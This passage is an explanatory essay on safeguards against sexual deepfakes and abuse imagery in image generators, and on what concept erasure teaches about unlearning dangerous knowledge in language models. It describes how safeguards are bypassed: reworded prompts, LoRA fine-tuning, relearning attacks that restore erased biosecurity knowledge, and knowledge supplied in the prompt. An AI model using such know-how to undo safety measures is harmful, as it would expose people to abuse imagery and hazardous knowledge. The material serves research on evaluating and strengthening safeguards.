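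A hosted service can instead check the faces in finished pictures. A program turns each face into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists for the protected people. This works however the user worded the prompt, even if the face came from an uploaded photograph. But the company has to store biometric data about everyone it protects, and even a low error rate can produce many false matches. Suppose it protects 1,000 people and the program wrongly matches one comparison in a million. A picture of an unrelated person then has about a 0.1% chance of being flagged. If each of the 4 billion pictures that OpenAI's users make in a week showed one such face, about 4 million would be flagged wrongly. Running the face check only on pictures that a nudity detector has already flagged would prevent most of these errors.

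A company might reasonably leave a politician's face in the model so that users can make satire, and use the face check only to block sexual pictures. Erasing the politician's identity from the model would prevent the satire as well as the sexual pictures.

### Why private people need a different safeguard

These measures do little for a schoolteacher or a classmate. The model never learned their faces or names, so there is nothing to erase. The user supplies the face by uploading a photograph or training a LoRA. Conger and colleagues found that some of the women whose pictures Grok altered appeared to be everyday users of X. A face check helps only if the person has already registered with the service. Protective changes to photographs, such as those made by Anti-DreamBooth, work only if the victim treated every published photograph before anyone copied it.

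Developers therefore have to restrict what the system can do with any face. They can either remove sexual content from the model altogether or limit photo editing.

An editing service can usefully compare each finished picture with the upload, and withhold the result if a detector finds an exposed body part that was not exposed in the original photograph. This works without identifying the person. It also fits the law, since Minnesota's ban depends on whether an intimate part is missing from the original photograph, and the EU exempts edits that don't increase exposure. The service should always compare with the first upload, because each edit in a series could look harmless on its own. A check for nudity alone would still have let through most of Grok's bikini pictures, so a company that wants to prevent those also needs a rule about revealing clothing.

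Under the EU regulation, systems intended for nude pictures of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. Ticking a box would hardly meet this standard, because the person who uploads the photograph may not be the person in it.

Removing nudity from the weights protects people the developer has never heard of, and it still works when someone runs the model at home. It also restricts other users the most, because art, medical pictures and lawful adult material become harder to make. Some of the most robust erasures nearly destroyed a model's ability to draw people.

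Adult nudity is also the practical target when developers use erasure to prevent child abuse imagery. They can't lawfully use abuse imagery with methods that need or generate pictures of the target, but they can use adult nudity. A model that can't draw nudity can't combine it with depictions of children, although it may still produce sexualised pictures of clothed children. Developers who want to keep adult nudity would have to remove children from the training data instead, which even the best filter in Creţu and colleagues' comparison did only partly.

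The table rates the safeguards against the four kinds of user. Its ratings for the retrainer apply to someone who has the model's weights on their own computer. If the retrainer uses a hosted fine-tuning service instead, the company running it can still check the generated images.

| Safeguard | Ordinary user | Prompt searcher | Local user | Retrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked names | Good for listed people | Weak | None | None |
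| Identity erased from the weights | Good for famous people | Partial | Partial | Very weak |
| Face check on finished pictures | Good for listed people | Fairly good | None | None |
| Block on edits that expose more of the body | Good | Fairly good | None | None |
| Nudity erased from the weights | Good | Depends on the method | Partial | Weak |

### What developers of open-weight models do

A developer who publishes a model's weights has to put safeguards in place before release. In April 2024 the child-safety organisation Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced voluntary commitments, with no penalties for breaking them. Companies including Stability AI, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Civitai agreed to remove abuse imagery from their training data, separate pictures of children from adult sexual content, test their models for abuse before release, and keep responding to misuse afterwards.

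Stability AI says it screens training data with classifiers for sexual content and lists of hashes of known abuse images. Screening doesn't stop a model from combining harmless concepts into harmful images.

Black Forest Labs, the company behind FLUX, describes a more complete process for FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an open-weight model from 2025 that can edit uploaded photographs. The company filtered sexual content from the original training data and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse imagery online, to filter known abuse images from the data for later training. It then fine-tuned the model in several rounds to suppress abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images. This is effectively concept erasure, though the company does not use that term. Outside testers tried to produce both kinds of image from text and from uploaded pictures,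 and the company released the weights only after a final test.

This is the right order of work, but the company's model card says only that the model resisted these attempts very well. It gives no failure rate, so outsiders can't compare the model with others. The card also doesn't report whether the suppression survives a LoRA trained on harmless pictures, a test that many published erasures fail. The licence requires users to filter or review outputs, but that doesn't stop people who ignore the licence.

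Websites that host models are another place to intervene, because most users download a LoRA instead of training one. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% depicted women, some of whom had only small followings on social media. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media reported that within weeks users had moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another hosting site. A ban on one site makes such models harder to find but doesn't remove them, and it has no effect on someone who can train their own.

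The IWF's figures suggest that these safeguards have not seriously hindered people who make abuse imagery. In a 2023 study of a single dark-web forum, the charity found 20,254 AI-generated pictures posted in one month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The charity identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These counts depend partly on where and how hard analysts looked, but a change in searching is unlikely to explain a rise of that size. The figures don't show which models people used, or whether those models had any safeguards.

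### Testing when the test images are illegal

Testers normally measure a safeguard by trying to produce the forbidden images and counting how often the safeguard fails. With child abuse imagery, each failure could mean the tester has committed a crime. Developers who avoid the test for this reason may release a model without knowing whether it can produce such images.

In November 2025 the British government introduced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that lets ministers authorise AI developers and child-safety organisations, such as the IWF, to test whether models can produce child abuse imagery, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Under the EU regulation, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail, where national law provides a defence. A developer therefore still has to check the law of each country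 where it tests, because a test that is lawful in one may be a crime in another.

Developers without such permission can test much of a system without making any illegal picture:

- They can test the prompt filter with the generator disconnected, because only the filter's decision matters.
- An organisation that lawfully holds abuse images can run the developer's output classifier on its own computers and report only how many images the classifier missed.
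- They can measure whether the model still draws adult nudity, using prompts about invented adults.
- For photograph editing, they can use volunteers who have given explicit consent, or generated faces that belong to nobody.
- They can test whether the model combines concepts by using a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did with children wearing glasses.

Testing a stand-in combination, such as children and glasses, gives the weakest evidence. A model may combine these much more easily than the concepts that worry the developer, or safety training may have blocked only the worrying combination. Testing for adult nudity is more informative, because a model that still generates it clearly retains one of the concepts needed for abuse imagery. If the model doesn't generate nudity, the tester should repeat the test after fine-tuning it on harmless pictures.

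Authorised testers should also run the lawful tests first, to limit how many illegal images they create. If a model fails 5% of the time, 3,000 attempts would produce about 150 abuse images, which someone may have to view and must then securely delete. A developer who has already found and fixed the weakness by testing with pictures of adults can reduce that number to a few or none.

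## What image models teach about unlearning in language models

Developers of language models also want to remove things from a trained model, such as expert knowledge of dangerous viruses. Researchers call this unlearning, and they have shared methods in both directions with those working on image generators.

Much of this work uses the same test, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but not the most sensitive details. Each has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

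### Reversed guidance in text

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, adapted ESD, the method that trains an image generator on reversed guidance. A language model gives every possible next token x_t a probability that depends on the text so far, x_<t. Their method, ELM, calculates this probability three times: without a prefix, after a prefix c₋ that presents the text as an expert's, and after a prefix c₊ that presents it as a novice's. It then trains the model towards

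$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\,|\,x_{<t})\left(\frac{P(x_t\,|\,c_+,x_{<t})}{P(x_t\,|\,c_-,x_{<t})}\right)^{\eta}$$

The logarithm shows the link with ESD:

$$\log P_{\text{erased}}=\log P-\eta\,\bigl[\log P(\cdot\,|\,c_-)-\log P(\cdot\,|\,c_+)\bigr]+\text{constant}$$

ELM uses ESD's formula with log-probabilities in place of noise predictions. The only other difference is that ESD compares the target with an empty prompt, while ELM compares the expert with the novice.

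Suppose the model gives a technical term and a vague one a probability of 50% each. The expert prefix changes this to 80% and 20%, and the novice prefix to 40% and 60%. With η = 1, ELM multiplies the original probabilities by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.2 = 3. After rescaling, the technical term is at 14% and the vague one at 86%.

ELM trains a small LoRA on early layers, with a preservation loss on other text. Smaller models also need a fluency loss, because otherwise they write gibberish when asked about the erased subject.

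RMU, which Li and colleagues introduced together with their questions, works on activations instead of output probabilities. It picks a random direction u and trains the model so that text about the target produces the same meaningless activations at one layer:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\left\lVert M_\theta(t)-c\,u\right\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\left\lVert M_\theta(t)-M_{\theta_0}(t)\right\rVert_2^2$$

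M(t) is the layer's activation for token t, c sets how large the meaningless activation is, and the last term preserves the activations for ordinary Wikipedia text. Later layers then have nothing useful to work with. Gandikota and colleagues compared the two methods on the biology questions and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects:

| Model | Method | Biology questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
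| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5% | 57.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 71.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 49.4% | 40.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.3% | 57.2% |

For Zephyr, they used the RMU model released by its creators. For Llama, they had to find RMU's settings themselves, so its poor result there is weaker evidence against RMU.

RMU has also been applied to image generation. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) began by applying it directly to the first layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. On a subset of I2P, the rate of nudity fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but the CLIP score also fell, from 0.310 to 0.187. They attribute the lower CLIP score to early layers holding features that many concepts share. Their own method still changes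 only the first layer's weights, but does so to move the encoder's final output for the target concept in a random direction.

### Rewording the question

Image generators often draw an erased object when a prompt describes it without naming it. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) tested language models for the same weakness by rewording multiple-choice questions. Adding filler text raised the accuracy of a model treated with the unlearning method ELM to 57.3%.

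Gandikota and colleagues had tested ELM with an automated prompt search, which still had not recovered the knowledge after 5,000 steps. They had also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the answers from the model's activations, and these did little better than chance. With the filler text added, probes could read the answers too. A simple change of wording had exposed knowledge that two more technical tests missed, so the lesson from image models also applies to language models.

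Rewording hardly affected RMU, but the study suggests that part of this robustness may come from a general loss of ability. It also found that some unlearned models had low accuracy because of the format of their answers. Similarly, a ruined picture from an image model can count as a successful erasure.

Other researchers found similar failures without any special attack. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tested unlearning methods by asking for the same facts in different everyday formats, and the methods performed poorly. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, describes models that give a made-up answer to a full question but the correct one when given only part of it. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues that many methods add wrong or irrelevant information without removing the old knowledge, which yes-or-no questions can still reveal.

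A few image methods left very little for any test to recover, so *Rethinking the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure and a New Method* (2025) goes too far when it concludes that existing algorithms do not remove any information from diffusion models. The same conclusion would also be too strong for language models.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

In Li and colleagues' test, RMU lowered Zephyr's MMLU score by only one point, but the model's accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the targets. The overall score can easily hide such losses because it averages 57 subjects. If all of them counted equally, a 25-point drop in virology alone would lower the score by 0.4 points. Similarly, FID can hide an image model's loss of a concept close to the one removed.

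More thorough unlearning can do more damage. Gandikota and colleagues compared the usual LoRA version of ELM with one that trained the chosen layers without restriction. The unrestricted version lowered Zephyr's accuracy on the biology questions to 25.4%, about the level of random guessing, compared with 29.7% for the LoRA version. But it scored only 45.2% on MMLU, compared with 56.6% for the LoRA version, and 3.4 for conversation, compared with 7.1 for the LoRA version and 7.3 for the original model.

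This only partly matches the pattern in image models, because the experiment measured how completely the model forgot, not how well it resisted attack. The suspicion about RMU is closer to what happened with STEREO, the robust image method that nearly destroyed a generator's ability to draw people. In both cases, the model may resist attack because it has become worse overall.

### A little retraining

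*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) modestly retrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone different unlearning methods. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, the RMU model regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. ELM resisted retraining somewhat better in its developers' own test. Training on the original biology texts raised its accuracy from 29.7% to 42.2%, recovering just over a third of what it had lost.

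Deliberate relearning therefore works in both fields, but the evidence on accidental relearning is more mixed. After guns had been erased from an image generator, training it on four photographs of a dog was enough to make some guns reappear. *BLUR* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where fine-tuning on harmless general text restored some biosecurity knowledge, and text that overlapped more with the erased material restored more. But *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which studied methods similar to RMU, found that a few related samples restored the knowledge fully and unrelated ones did not.

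*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the return of erased knowledge to syntax, the form of the sentences. If that is right, training on text about a different subject could still undo the unlearning when its sentences are built like the erased ones. This might explain some of the disagreement. The paper also describes a comparison that many image studies lack, in which a model that never had the knowledge gets the same harmless training and should not acquire it.

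*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a result that goes against the pattern. It erased facts on five topics with its own method, JensUn, and then retrained the model on two of them. The model answered only 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. NPO+SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning, reached 58% in another of the paper's retraining tests. Facts on one topic contain little information about another, so JensUn had an easier task than an image method whose attacker has pictures of the target. Still, JensUn's erasure did not fail all at once, the way ESD's did when image models were trained on new celebrities.

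### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dangerous biology. The strict filter removed every document flagged by a list of terms, between 8% and 9% of the data. A milder filter first had a classifier check some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

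The filtered models were then trained on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens from biology papers. They resisted this far better than models protected after training, whose protections earlier attacks had usually broken within a few hundred steps. The filtered models also showed no loss on general tests, so robustness need not damage other knowledge if a developer builds it in from the start.

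The difference between the approaches was even clearer after training on harmless text. Circuit breaking, the main comparison method, scrambles a model's activations for harmful text. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective but did not change the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone who can run it can also run a longer attack. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training material, since the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to produce.

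This result holds less well for image generators. Filtered generators could still draw children, and a small LoRA was enough to teach Stable Diffusion an unfamiliar Pokémon. The difference probably lies in what the developer wants to remove. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. In their tests, models trained on data filtered for toxicity were not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered ones. Nudity resembles toxic language because a generator can piece it together from common material. A generator can also learn a face or a character from only a few pictures.

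### Where the comparison fails

Counting forbidden outputs works for image generators because a person can see whether a picture shows nudity. The same count would miss a language model's help with something dangerous if none of its answers looked dangerous. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks only for an explanation of the parts they don't understand. That explanation may cover a single harmless-looking reaction.

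Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem but are a poor substitute. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

Language models can also work out facts that a developer removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, and hardly anyone would want a model without it. Image generators combine concepts too, but a language model can reason through many steps to reach a fact that was in none of its training documents.

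A user can even supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it and filtering complement each other, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with the abstract. Image generators have a similar weakness when users upload pictures. But a company that controls access to its model could benefit from this ability by giving only trusted users a database of the sensitive material.

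Language models can follow an instruction to avoid a subject, although Bogen and colleagues call such instructions imprecise. These instructions don't work with image generators. *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* (2026) shows one still drawing a concept after being instructed in the prompt to forget it, probably because the instruction has to name the concept.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

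Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims. Removal means that particular training data no longer influence the model, which only retraining without those data can guarantee. Suppression means that the model or the system around it is less likely to produce certain outputs. By these definitions, nearly every erasure method for image generators is suppression, including those that seem to destroy a concept rather than avoid it.

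A suppressed fact can remain in a model's weights, and restricting the training data doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce the unwanted output. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were visitors' photographs from places such as Disney World. A developer could remove those photographs as well, but it isn't clear where to stop. Leaving out everything that might help the model draw Spiderman could mean leaving out comics, spiders and people in red and blue.

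The aims can even conflict. An output filter has to recognise Spiderman to block him, so the system as a whole must retain some information about him.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that technical methods will improve much soon. *Deep Ignorance* partly answers this doubt, because removing training documents suppressed a whole field of knowledge. However, its models still used that knowledge when a prompt supplied it.

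Whether to aim for removal or suppression depends on the complaint. Artists who object to unlicensed training are asking for removal, while those who object to imitations are asking for suppression, and retraining without their pictures might not stop the imitations. Privacy law contains both ideas. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but in 2019 the EU's highest court accepted that Google could meet such requests by hiding search results in EU countries, without necessarily deleting the underlying data.
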